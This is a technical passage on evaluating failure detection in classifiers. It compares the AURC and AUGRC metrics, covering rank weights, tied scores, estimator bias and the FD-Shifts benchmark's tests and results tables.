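weight of a failure at rank t = (1/N) · Σ 1/k, for k from t to N

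The weights of the N ranks add up to 1, so the average weight is 1/N. The table shows the weights for a test set of 10,000 inputs as multiples of this average.

| Rank of the failure | Weight, relative to the average rank |
|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 9.79 |
| 100 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 (least confident) | 0.0001 |

The most confident failure counts about 14 times as much as a failure ranked in the middle. Traub and colleagues consider this excessive, which is their main reason for proposing a different metric.

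In the twenty-input example, A's failure at rank 6 contributes 0.066 to its AURC of 0.275, nearly a quarter of the total, while its failure at rank 20 contributes only 0.0025.

The weights also distinguish AURC from AUROC, which penalizes every wrongly ordered pair equally. If a failure at rank t changes places with a correct prediction just below it, AURC falls by 1/(N · t), so the same swap lowers AURC more near the top. A has four wrongly ordered pairs and B has twelve, but B's excess AURC is less than twice A's because A's wrongly ordered pairs are between ranks 6 and 10, while B's single misplaced correct prediction is at the bottom.

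### Tied scores and the end of the curve

The definition by Geifman and colleagues assumes that all N confidence scores are different, as does the one Galil and El-Yaniv use in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. In practice, methods often give several inputs the same score, especially 0 or 1. No threshold can separate tied inputs, so the system has to accept or reject them together.

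Suppose four of ten inputs share the top score of 1.0, and one of the four is a failure. No threshold can separate the four, so their only real operating point is 40% coverage with a selective risk of 25%. A program that accepts them one at a time still has to put them in some order. The four steps add 0.208 to AURC if the failure comes first and 0.025 if it comes last.

Jaeger and colleagues found this fault in the code by Geifman and colleagues, which gave each tied input its own point on the curve. The order within a tie was arbitrary, which added noise to the result.

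They found a different fault in the ConfidNet developers' code. The curve had no defined end point, so the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach. In the example, the part of the curve below 40% coverage would add nothing to AURC, even though one of the four accepted answers is wrong. The error favored methods that gave their top score to many inputs.

Jaeger and colleagues' revised version places points only where the confidence score changes, and adds a point at zero coverage with the same risk as the last real point. In the example, the risk stays at 25% from 40% coverage down to zero, which adds 0.1 to the area. Breaking the tie at random would add the same amount on average.

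Their formula joins neighboring points with straight lines, while the simple average treats the curve as a series of steps. With twenty inputs, the choice makes a noticeable difference, and straight lines give 0.260 for A and 0.281 for B. Without ties, the two results differ by at most 1/(2N), which is negligible for a test set of thousands.

Joining points on the curve with straight lines has a larger effect when a score has very few distinct values. If the two-group score above gave every input in a group the same value, the formula would produce an AURC of 0.104 at 75% accuracy, whereas ordering each group at random gives 0.117 on average. The difference arises because selective risk rises along a curve as the lower group enters, and the straight line runs below that curve. A coarse score can therefore get a slightly lower AURC without ranking inputs any better.

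### What AURC estimates

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a different AURC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, asked what value the calculation approaches as the sample grows. They define G as an input's percentile by confidence, so that G = 0.99 means that 99% of inputs have a score no higher. The population AURC is then the average loss, with each input weighted by

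α = −ln(1 − G)

The formula follows from the same reasoning as the rank weights. The system accepts an input at percentile G whenever coverage is at least 1 − G. At coverage u, a failure adds 1/u to the selective risk, and integrating 1/u from 1 − G to 1 gives the weight, −ln(1 − G). At the 99th percentile this is 4.61, which matches the weight for rank 100 of 10,000 in the table.

The average of α over all inputs is 1, so Zhou and colleagues describe AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary risk. A model with the same error rate at every confidence level has an AURC equal to its error rate. AURC is lower when errors are concentrated among the lower-confidence inputs.

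The usual AURC calculation estimates an input's weight, α, from its rank in the sample. Zhou and colleagues show that these estimates are biased upward for less confident inputs and downward for the most confident ones. One reason is that α has no upper limit, whereas its estimate can't exceed 2.72 in a sample of eight inputs. They also study a second estimator, which puts the expected percentile directly into the logarithm and always gives slightly lower weights.

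The weights are largest and least certain at the top of the ranking. With 1,000 test inputs, the expected squared error of a weight is about 0.001 at the median of the ranking and about 1.6 for the input with the highest confidence.

Both AURC estimators approach the population value as the sample size n grows. Their error is of order √(ln(n)/n), which shrinks only a little more slowly than the usual 1/√n for an average. Going from 100 to 10,000 test inputs shrinks the bound by a factor of about 7, compared with 10 for an average.

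Zhou and colleagues tested this on networks trained for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on language models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. They split each test set at random into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs, calculated AURC on each batch, and compared the results with the value for the whole test set. The error of both estimators fell steadily as the batches grew.

The experiments also included SELE, a simpler score that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* had offered as an approximation to AURC. Its weights increase in proportion to rank. SELE was clearly too low, doubled SELE was usually too high, and larger batches did not reliably reduce SELE's error. Doubled SELE was supposed to be an upper bound on AURC, but Zhou and colleagues disprove this with an example of five inputs in which only the one with the highest confidence is a failure. AURC gives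 that failure a weight of 2.28, and doubled SELE gives it 2.

The comparison somewhat favors the two AURC estimators, because the reference value is the same AURC formula applied to all the test inputs. It shows that estimates from small batches agree with the value from the full test set, but the full test set is itself a finite sample. SELE uses different weights even with unlimited data, so it should not be expected to converge to the same number.

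Zhou and colleagues also used the estimators as training losses. Fine-tuning with the second estimator instead of the standard cross-entropy loss reduced test-set AURC by about 5% to 13% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and by about 2% to 5% on CIFAR-100. SELE worked about as well, although it estimates AURC poorly.

None of these experiments included novel inputs, and Zhou and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. In a pooled test, the designer chooses the share of novel inputs, and that choice defines the population. A larger sample makes the estimate for that mixture more precise, but it can't show whether the mixture resembles the inputs the system will receive in use.

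### The case for AURC

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric for failure detection because it works with any confidence score and gives one number that includes the classifier's accuracy. The scores don't have to be probabilities, so AURC can be used to compare distances, learned scores and softmax outputs. Averaging over coverages also fixes a trade-off between accuracy and AUROC, so researchers don't have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

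The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) modifies average precision, a familiar ranking metric. With correct predictions as the class to find, average precision takes the share of accepted answers that are correct each time another correct prediction is accepted, and averages these shares. It is therefore a perfect 1 whenever all the failures are ranked below all the correct predictions, however many failures there are. AURC averages the risk, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it includes the steps where failures are accepted, so every failure raises it.

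Systems X and Y from the discussion of failure AUROC show the difference. They rank the same ten inputs identically, but Y makes two more errors at the bottom of the ranking. The excess and normalized values in the table use the exact optimum for ten inputs.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 6 | 6, 9, 10 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.096 |
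| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Normalized AURC (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.13 |

X, the system with fewer errors, scores better than Y only on AURC. Every rank has a positive weight, so turning a correct prediction into a failure always makes AURC worse if the ranking stays the same. Y scores better on excess and normalized AURC because these metrics don't penalize a system for errors that would remain at high coverage even with a perfect ranking.

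Jaeger and colleagues reject excess AURC for this reason, arguing that it turns AURC back into a pure ranking metric. That is slightly too strong, since excess AURC still changes with accuracy, but their practical concern is justified. In their CIFAR-100 results, dropout has a lower AURC than ConfidNet (0.067 versus 0.073). Subtracting the optimum for each classifier's accuracy leaves about 0.034 for dropout and 0.033 for ConfidNet, which reverses the order. Plain AURC is the relevant figure for choosing a complete system, while excess AURC is more useful for checking whether a particular classifier has a badly chosen confidence score.

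The formula counts each novel input as a failure at its rank, just as it does a misclassified input. Adding novel inputs raises the lowest AURC that any method can reach. In the twenty-input example, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.031 on the ten familiar inputs alone and 0.248 with the ten novel inputs added. An AURC from a test with many novel inputs is therefore not comparable with one from a test on only familiar inputs, even for the same classifier and confidence score.

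## Generalized risk and the 2024 proposal to replace AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives heavy weight to confident failures because it averages selective risk over all thresholds. In their view, selective risk is suitable for evaluating a system with a fixed threshold but should not be averaged this way. They propose replacing AURC with the area under the generalized-risk-coverage curve (AUGRC).

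### Failing and getting past the threshold

Selective risk is a conditional probability: if the system has accepted an input, how likely is the answer to be wrong? Generalized risk is a joint probability, the chance that the classifier gets an input wrong and the system accepts it anyway:

generalized risk = accepted failures ÷ all inputs = coverage × selective risk

In the example with ten pictures, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.94 increases the selective risk from 25% to 33%, but the generalized risk stays at 10% because the house number is the only silent failure at both thresholds. A stricter threshold cannot raise the generalized risk, since rejecting an input cannot create a silent failure.

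Traub and colleagues think the two risks are useful to different people. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted answers are wrong, which is the selective risk. A researcher comparing methods hasn't chosen a threshold yet, so they don't know which scans the system will accept. They want to know how often, among all incoming scans, the system will fail silently, which is the generalized risk.

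Traub and colleagues acknowledge that generalized-risk-coverage curves correspond to the "error-retention curves" that Malinin and Gales had already introduced in 2020.

### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues list five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- Task alignment: the metric depends both on how many failures the classifier makes and on how well the confidence score ranks them.
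- Monotonicity: if one of these two factors improves and the other stays the same, the metric improves.
- Ranking interpretability: the penalty for a bad ranking reflects how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as it does in AUROC.
- Score flexibility: the metric works with any confidence score, including scores that don't come from the classifier's output.
- Error flexibility: the metric works with measures of error other than right or wrong, such as those for overlapping regions in image segmentation.

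They find that AUGRC meets all five and that the existing metrics do not. The table gives the main failures they report.

| Metric | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|
| AURC, excess AURC, normalized AURC | Monotonicity, ranking interpretability |
| Failure AUROC | Task alignment, monotonicity, error flexibility |
| OC-AUC | Task alignment, monotonicity, error flexibility |
| F1-AUC | Monotonicity, error flexibility |
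| Negative log-likelihood, Brier score | Monotonicity, score flexibility, error flexibility |

AURC can work with graded errors, but Traub and colleagues expect these to make the extra weight on confident failures more of a problem.

OC-AUC (Oracle-Model Collaborative AUC) sets the errors on one side of a fixed confidence threshold to zero, as if a reviewer had corrected them, and then calculates the failure AUROC. It therefore has the same weaknesses as failure AUROC.

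The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. They fail monotonicity because a change in calibration can offset the effect of a change in ranking on the score.

F1-AUC averages the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, over all coverages, and higher values are better. For a perfect ranking it equals 2 · acc · [1 + ln(¼ · (1 + 1/acc))]. This expression peaks at an accuracy of about 56% and then falls, so a more accurate classifier can get a worse score. For example, a perfect ranking scores 0.69 at 75% accuracy and 0.63 at 95%.

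The requirement of ranking interpretability strongly affects which metrics satisfy this list. It requires a penalty based on swaps, which rules out any metric that deliberately gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The verdict on monotonicity also depends on measuring ranking quality by failure AUROC. If "a better ranking" meant only that some failures move down and none move up, AURC would always improve with the ranking too.

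### Two random inputs

When each prediction is simply right or wrong, we can derive AUGRC by drawing two test inputs at random. Let the confidence score of the first input be the threshold. Doing this many times gives every coverage the same chance, so AUGRC is the probability that the second input is a failure and ranks above the first. This can happen in two ways:

- Both inputs are failures, with probability (1 − acc)². Each of them is equally likely to rank higher, so this case contributes ½ · (1 − acc)².
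- The first input is a correct prediction and the second is a failure, with probability acc · (1 − acc). The failure ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC_f, where AUROC_f is the failure AUROC.

Adding the two gives the formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

In a test with novel inputs, acc is the share of correct predictions among all inputs and AUROC_f is the pooled failure AUROC.

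Traub and colleagues describe the result slightly differently, as the probability that two random inputs are both failures, or that one is a failure and has a higher score than the other, which is classified correctly. That probability is twice AUGRC, because it counts every pair of failures in full and either input can be the failure in a mixed pair.

For methods A and B from the twenty-input example, acc is 0.4, so the second term is 0.18 for both. With pooled failure AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.875, the first term is 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B. AUGRC is therefore 0.19 for A and 0.21 for B. If coverage were picked at random, a system using method A would silently fail on 19% of all inputs on average.

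The second term is also the best value any confidence score can reach with a given classifier. A random ranking has a failure AUROC of 0.5, which gives an AUGRC of ½ · (1 − acc). AUGRC ranges from 0 to 0.5.

The derivatives show that AUGRC improves with either factor:

∂AUGRC/∂AUROC_f = −acc · (1 − acc)

∂AUGRC/∂acc = −acc · (1 − AUROC_f) − AUROC_f · (1 − acc)

Both derivatives are negative whenever accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1. Their ratio shows how many points of failure AUROC have the same effect as one point of accuracy. The ratio is about 1.7 at 75% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.88, and about 2.2 at 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.94.

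For ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, the formula gives these values:

| AUGRC × 1000 | ConfidNet | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking term | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Accuracy term | 35.6 | 30.0 |
| Total | 57.4 | 53.1 |

ConfidNet gains 1.4 from its better ranking and loses 5.6 from its extra errors. Traub and colleagues measured totals of 57.5 and 53.1, which the formula reproduces almost exactly. AURC doesn't split into two terms like these.

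If all the confidence scores belong to one classifier with fixed predictions, the accuracy term is the same for all of them. AUGRC then ranks them exactly as failure AUROC does, so reporting both does not add information about their ranking.

### Ten predictions where the metrics disagree

The next table compares three rankings of ten predictions. The first two have two failures each, and the last has three.

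| | Failures at ranks 1 and 10 | Failures at ranks 5 and 6 | Failures at ranks 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.165 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.259 |

The first two rankings have the same accuracy, failure AUROC and AUGRC, but the first has about twice the AURC. Its most confident answer is wrong, and this one failure accounts for 0.293 of its 0.303 AURC. The first ranking's selective risk is 100% at 10% coverage and still 25% at 40% coverage, while the second has no silent failures at 40% coverage. But from 60% to 90% coverage, the first ranking has half the risk of the second.

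The ranking with three failures is worse than the first one in both accuracy and failure AUROC, yet it has a lower AURC. Traub and colleagues call this a breach of monotonicity and show the same effect with twenty predictions.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models with the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve at every point exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve at every point. If the curves of two such models don't cross, AURC and AUGRC must favor the same model. If the curves cross, the two metrics can disagree because they weight coverages differently.

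### Checking the rank weight

A count of steps gives the weight of a single failure. The failure at rank t joins the accepted inputs at step t and remains there until step N, which makes N − t + 1 steps. It adds 1/N to the generalized risk at each of them, and the average over all N steps is:

weight of a failure at rank t = (N − t + 1) ÷ N²

Traub and colleagues print N − t − 1 in the numerator, which must be a mistake. With ten predictions, their version would give a failure at rank 10 a weight of −0.01, so an error there would improve the metric.

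With the corrected weight, failures at ranks 1 and 10 contribute (10 + 1)/100, and failures at ranks 5 and 6 contribute (6 + 5)/100. Both totals are 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 from the formula with AUROC. They differ because the step sum treats the curve as a staircase, while the formula joins its points with straight lines.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), which uses AUGRC to choose between models, gives the exact difference. The staircase adds 1/(2N²) for each failure, so the total difference is the error rate divided by 2N. In the twenty-input example the difference is 0.015, and the step sums are 0.205 for A and 0.225 for B. With 10,000 inputs and an error rate of 5%, the difference is only 0.0000025. The paper includes a warning that the choice can change a comparison. This can happen only if the two models make different numbers of errors and their results are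 very close.

Linear interpolation also handles tied scores better for AUGRC than for AURC. If the system accepts a tied group in random order, the expected number of accepted failures grows linearly, so interpolation gives the same area as averaging over all the orders. Coarse scores therefore don't get the small advantage they get from linear interpolation of a selective-risk curve.

Under the 2024 proposal, the weight of a failure falls linearly from the most confident input to the least. In a large test set, the most confident failure counts twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. Under AURC, the ratio is about 14 for 10,000 inputs.

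### How often the ranking changes

Traub and colleagues tested the practical effect with 13 confidence scores on the FD-Shifts benchmark, using familiar test images from six datasets. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, picking images at random with replacement until each sample was as large as the original set. On each sample, they averaged each metric over the training runs and ranked the 13 scores. They then ordered the scores by average rank.

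The 2024 study tested whether the rankings were stable by comparing the scores in pairs across the samples with one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. The Holm correction kept the chance of any false positive at 5% for each metric and dataset. Most rankings were stable by this test. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

The tests are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers can draw any number of bootstrap samples, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The samples also reuse the same trained networks, so the tests account for variation in the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

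The paper's second set of results, calculated on the original test sets, shows a smaller effect. In these rankings, which methods make the top three changes on only three datasets: CIFAR-10, BREEDS (photographs from ImageNet with broader class labels) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

The change on BREEDS comes from the choice of training settings. Predictive entropy from a Deep Gamblers network ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC, but Traub and colleagues had selected the network's settings separately for each metric. When the settings were chosen by AUGRC for both metrics, the same method tied for first by AURC, and the top three no longer changed between metrics. The metric still affects the results, because researchers use metrics to choose settings, but this is a different effect from two metrics ranking the same network differently.

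On SVHN, Monte Carlo dropout moved from fourth to second. Its AUGRC × 1000 was 3.40, compared with 3.41 for the two methods tied for third, a difference too small to affect most people's choice of method.

The results with novel inputs also vary. AURC and AUGRC ranked all 13 scores identically for networks trained on SVHN and tested with CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet moved from ninth by AURC to fourth by AUGRC, though the methods were again close together, with AUGRC × 1000 between 163 and 168.

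### A few doubtful labels on CIFAR-10

The best example of a disagreement between metrics that matters is on CIFAR-10. Traub and colleagues compared the score from Deep Gamblers, which trains a network with an extra output for abstaining, with the predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. In the comparison they illustrate, Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and higher failure AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC.

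Four of the 446 errors Deep Gamblers made in this test had a large effect, producing the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, at coverages of up to about 27%. Traub and colleagues examined the images behind both methods' most confident failures and found that many were ambiguous or mislabeled. If the label is wrong, the network may have been right, and AURC penalizes such cases most heavily.

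This is one pair of methods on one dataset, but the averages over five training runs show the same disagreement. Deep Gamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while dropout entropy ranked fifth and seventh. Their AUGRC × 1000 values were 4.40 and 4.73. The ranks stayed the same when the settings chosen by AUGRC were used for both metrics, so here, unlike on BREEDS, the metrics disagree about the same networks.

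Averaging over training runs can't remove the effect of doubtful labels, because all five networks are tested on the same images. Traub and colleagues say only that AURC may amplify the influence of label noise. Correcting the labels and recalculating both metrics would show how much of the difference comes from the doubtful labels.

### The case for keeping AURC

Generalized risk can be low even when every answer a system gives is wrong. A system that answers 10% of its inputs and gets every answer wrong has a generalized risk of 10%, the same as a system that answers every input and gets 10% wrong. For a person who receives an answer, the first system is useless and the second may be acceptable. Selective risk distinguishes the two because it measures the error rate among answered inputs, which is 100% for the first system and 10% for the second.

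Traub and colleagues accept this for systems in use, and recommend reporting the selective risk at the chosen threshold. They also suggest a partial AUGRC, computed over only part of the curve, for cases where a user knows that some coverages are irrelevant. In the twenty-input example, a partial AUGRC for coverages up to 35% would favor method B, which has no silent failures in that range.

Fixed thresholds can also reveal limits that an average over all coverages hides. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing rare diseases. For the rarest diseases, the models' first suggestion was right in at most 4.6% of cases. At 10% coverage, at most 46% of the accepted answers could be correct, even with a perfect confidence score. A hospital that required 50% of accepted answers to be correct would need a better model, lower coverage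 or a lower target, regardless of the area under either curve.

This still leaves the question of which average to use when comparing methods in general. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. AUGRC is the expected generalized risk under the same assumption. So the claim that selective risk is unsuitable for averaging is a judgment about what matters to researchers and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

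Because generalized risk is coverage times selective risk, AUGRC gives more weight to selective risk at high coverage. Coverages below 10% receive a tenth of the weight in AURC but only a hundredth in AUGRC, and half of AUGRC's weight falls on coverages above 71%. A designer who wants a system to answer only the clearest cases and pass the rest to people has good reason to prefer AURC. AUGRC's weighting is more useful for a system that should answer nearly everything.

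Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, study Android malware detectors that send their least certain cases to analysts. They most want to measure the errors in which a detector confidently calls a malicious app harmless, because those apps never reach an analyst. They considered AUGRC as a headline metric but chose excess AURC, which gives such errors more weight. Because excess AURC still depends on the error rate, they read it together with the detector's performance without rejection. In their tests, the rankings from AUGRC and excess AURC had a correlation of 0.91, so the choice made a limited difference overall.

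The extra weight on confident failures is therefore useful if the labels are right, because a confident failure passes almost any threshold. In a test set with doubtful labels, though, a few images can determine the result. Inspecting the most confident failures, as Traub and colleagues did, is an easy way to check whether their labels are right.

Neither AURC nor AUGRC accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes its more serious errors with higher confidence. The same is true of AUGRC when it scores each prediction only as right or wrong.

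Researchers have not settled on either metric. Zhou and colleagues discuss the criticism of AURC in their 2025 paper on the metric, but keep using it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) relates AURC's weights to those of the inverse focal loss, a loss function for training classifiers. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports AURC for image classifiers, along with selective risk at four fixed coverages from 50% to 90%.

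*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also uses AURC, and reports failure AUROC and accuracy with it. Readers who prefer AUGRC can calculate it from failure AUROC and accuracy. Those two numbers aren't enough to calculate AURC, which also depends on where the failures are in the ranking.

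## FD-Shifts: how it tests and what it found

AURC and AUGRC each reduce a test to one number, which depends on the inputs the designer chooses. FD-Shifts, the benchmark introduced in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* (2022), has 23 tests: six on familiar inputs, six under covariate shift and eleven with novel inputs. Jaeger and colleagues used it to compare confidence scores from all four fields by AURC.

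FD-Shifts sets three requirements for comparing failure detection methods. A single metric should work for every kind of confidence score and count any effect a method has on the classifier's accuracy. The tests should cover a realistic range of shifts, as studies of classifier robustness already do. If the purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, the labels should record those mistakes, not whether an input comes from a new distribution.

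### Classifiers and confidence scores

The benchmark fixes the type of network for each dataset. One set of results uses small convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as VGG-13 and ResNet-50. The other uses a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the benchmark's classes. Methods with their own training procedure still produce different networks, so their predictions can differ.

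| Confidence score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | The highest class probability |
| Predictive entropy | How evenly the probabilities spread over the classes (less spread means more confidence) |
| Maximum logit | The largest raw output, before softmax |
| Dropout versions of these three | The same quantities, from 50 Monte Carlo dropout runs |
| Expected entropy | The average entropy of the 50 separate runs |
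| Mutual information | The entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the expected entropy, which is high when the runs disagree |
| ConfidNet | A second network's estimate of the probability given to the true class |
| Deep Gamblers | The network's extra output for abstaining |
| DeVries and Taylor | A confidence output that the network learns along with the classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | How far the network's features lie from those of the nearest known class |

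The maximum logit comes from work on novel classes, where researchers argued that softmax discards useful information. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs 10 and 9.9 for one image, and 4 and 0 for another. Softmax gives the first image a confidence of 0.52 and the second 0.98, but the maximum logit ranks the first image higher. If both images are familiar, the softmax ranking is more sensible, because the two classes are nearly tied for the first image. If the second image is novel and its outputs are low because the network recognizes little in it, the maximum logit ranking is better.

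For the Mahalanobis score, let f be the network's features for an input, μ the average features of a known class, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. The squared distance to that class is:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. The system computes the distance to every class and treats a small distance to the nearest one as high confidence. An image can be close to two classes at once, so the confidence score can be high even when the classifier has little basis for choosing between them.

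The Mahalanobis method was the reported state of the art for detecting novel inputs, but it relied on the pretrained ViT. If it had been compared with scores from the small CNNs, any difference could have come from the network rather than the score, so Jaeger and colleagues also ran the softmax, logit and dropout scores on the ViT. They ran ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's method only on the CNNs. FD-Shifts therefore doesn't compare Mahalanobis distance with these three methods on the same network.

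Jaeger and colleagues also computed the softmax score of the Deep Gamblers network, averaged over dropout runs, because its unusual loss function might improve the classifier itself. They wanted to include OpenHybrid, another method for novel inputs, but could not reproduce its published results.

### Datasets and shifts

| Dataset | Classification task | Covariate shift | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
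| CAMELYON-17 | Tumor or normal tissue | Slides from another hospital | None |
| iWildCam | Animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera locations absent from training | 40% of the classes, held out |
| BREEDS | 13 broad categories of ImageNet photographs | Subtypes absent from training | None |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes of small photographs | Corruptions; held-out subtypes | CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet |
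| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes of small photographs | Corruptions | CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet |
| SVHN | Digits in photographs of house numbers | None | 40% of the digits, held out; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |

For the corruption tests, Jaeger and colleagues used 15 types of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensity levels, and averaged the AURC over the levels. For the subtype test on CIFAR-100, they trained classifiers to predict its broader groups of classes and left one random class per group out of training. Images from a left-out class still belong to a group the classifier has learned, so it can classify them correctly.

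FD-Shifts treats held-out classes as near novelty, along with either CIFAR dataset when the classifier was trained on the other. It treats the other novel datasets as far novelty. TinyImageNet contains photographs of cats and dogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Unless these images are removed first, the rule that counts every prediction on a novel input as wrong will mark some correct predictions as failures.

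Only iWildCam and the two CIFAR datasets include tests of both covariate shift and novel inputs. CAMELYON-17, the only medical dataset, has no novel inputs, so the benchmark does not test how any score handles a slide showing a disease absent from the classifier's training data.

The covariate-shift tests appear to contain only shifted images. The ConfidNet classifier's accuracy is 44.9% on the CIFAR-100 corruption test and 73.3% on familiar images. If half the images in the corruption test were familiar, its accuracy on the corrupted half would be only about 17%, which is implausibly low for an average that includes mildly corrupted images.

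The tests can therefore miss a flaw in how a score ranks familiar images against corrupted ones. A score could rank images well within each group, and so do well on both tests, while giving every corrupted image more confidence than any familiar one. In a system that receives both kinds of image, a strict threshold would then accept only corrupted images, including some that the classifier gets wrong, and reject every familiar image.

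### The missing misclassified inputs

In the tests with novel inputs, Jaeger and colleagues keep the familiar inputs that the classifier gets right but remove the ones it misclassifies before calculating AURC. All the failures in these tests are therefore novel inputs, while all the failures in the tests on familiar inputs are misclassifications. No result in the main table tests one threshold against both kinds of failure, although the paper argues that they belong to the same task.

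Jaeger and colleagues removed these inputs to keep the tests focused on new classes. Counting them as failures would also have removed outlier AUROC's reward for confident errors, but a change in the score could then come from better handling of either kind of failure. With these inputs removed, the score depends only on how correct predictions rank against novel inputs.

The classifier's accuracy still affects the result. A less accurate classifier leaves fewer correct predictions in the test while the number of novel inputs stays the same, so failures make up a larger share and even a perfect ranking has a higher AURC. The table shows the best possible AURC for a test that starts with 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel inputs.

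| | 75% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 750 | 950 |
| Best AURC, misclassified inputs removed | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| Best AURC, misclassified inputs counted as failures | 0.257 | 0.171 |

Removing the misclassified inputs roughly halves the advantage of the more accurate classifier, from 0.086 to 0.046. (Jaeger and colleagues write that higher accuracy still leads to "higher AURC scores", but they must mean better scores, since lower AURC is better.)

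The ViT results on the held-out iWildCam classes show how strongly factors other than overall ranking quality can affect AURC. As noted earlier, predictive entropy did slightly better on P(C above O) than the maximum logit averaged over dropout runs. Yet its AURC × 1000 is worse, at 266 compared with 173. The difference must come from the share of correct predictions in the test, from where the most confident failures fall, or from both, but AURC alone doesn't show which.

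Removing misclassified inputs also makes a threshold look safer than it is. In the twenty-input example, method B's ten most confident inputs are seven correct predictions, two misclassified inputs and one novel input. If all twenty inputs arrive together, a system that accepts these ten has a selective risk of 30%. At the same threshold, a test built by the FD-Shifts rule would contain seven correct predictions and one novel input, for a selective risk of 12.5%. A test on familiar inputs alone would also understate the risk, with two errors in nine answers, or 22%.

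Readers can partly recover the pooled result. The pooled failure AUROC is a weighted average of two probabilities. The first is the probability that a correctly classified input scores above a misclassified one, which the familiar test measures. The second is the probability that a correctly classified input scores above a novel one, which the novel test measures after misclassified inputs are removed. Jaeger and colleagues report accuracy and failure AUROC for all their experiments in an appendix. Readers who also know the number of inputs of each kind can estimate the pooled failure AUROC, and from it the pooled AUGRC.

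Two AURC values can't be combined this way, because the weight of a failure depends on how many inputs of every kind rank above it. Calculating a pooled AURC requires the confidence scores themselves. Jaeger and colleagues published their code and trained models, so other researchers can run the missing test.

### No method beat softmax across the range

In their abstract, Jaeger and colleagues call a simple softmax baseline the "overall best performing method". The table gives AURC × 1000 for some of the CNN tests. Values can be compared only within a row, partly because the share of failures differs between test sets.

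| Test (CNN) | Softmax | Dropout softmax | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CAMELYON-17, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
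| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 290 | 311 | 327 |
| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | 291 | 338 |
| SVHN, held-out digits | 132 | 164 | 131 | 132 | 124 | 154 |

ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the method by DeVries and Taylor all learn a confidence score during training. Across the benchmark's twelve tests on familiar or covariate-shifted inputs, these three methods beat the better of the two softmax baselines in four of 36 comparisons. Three of the four are on CAMELYON-17. The other is on familiar CIFAR-10 images, where DeVries and Taylor's method has an AURC × 1000 of 5.22 and dropout softmax has 5.23.

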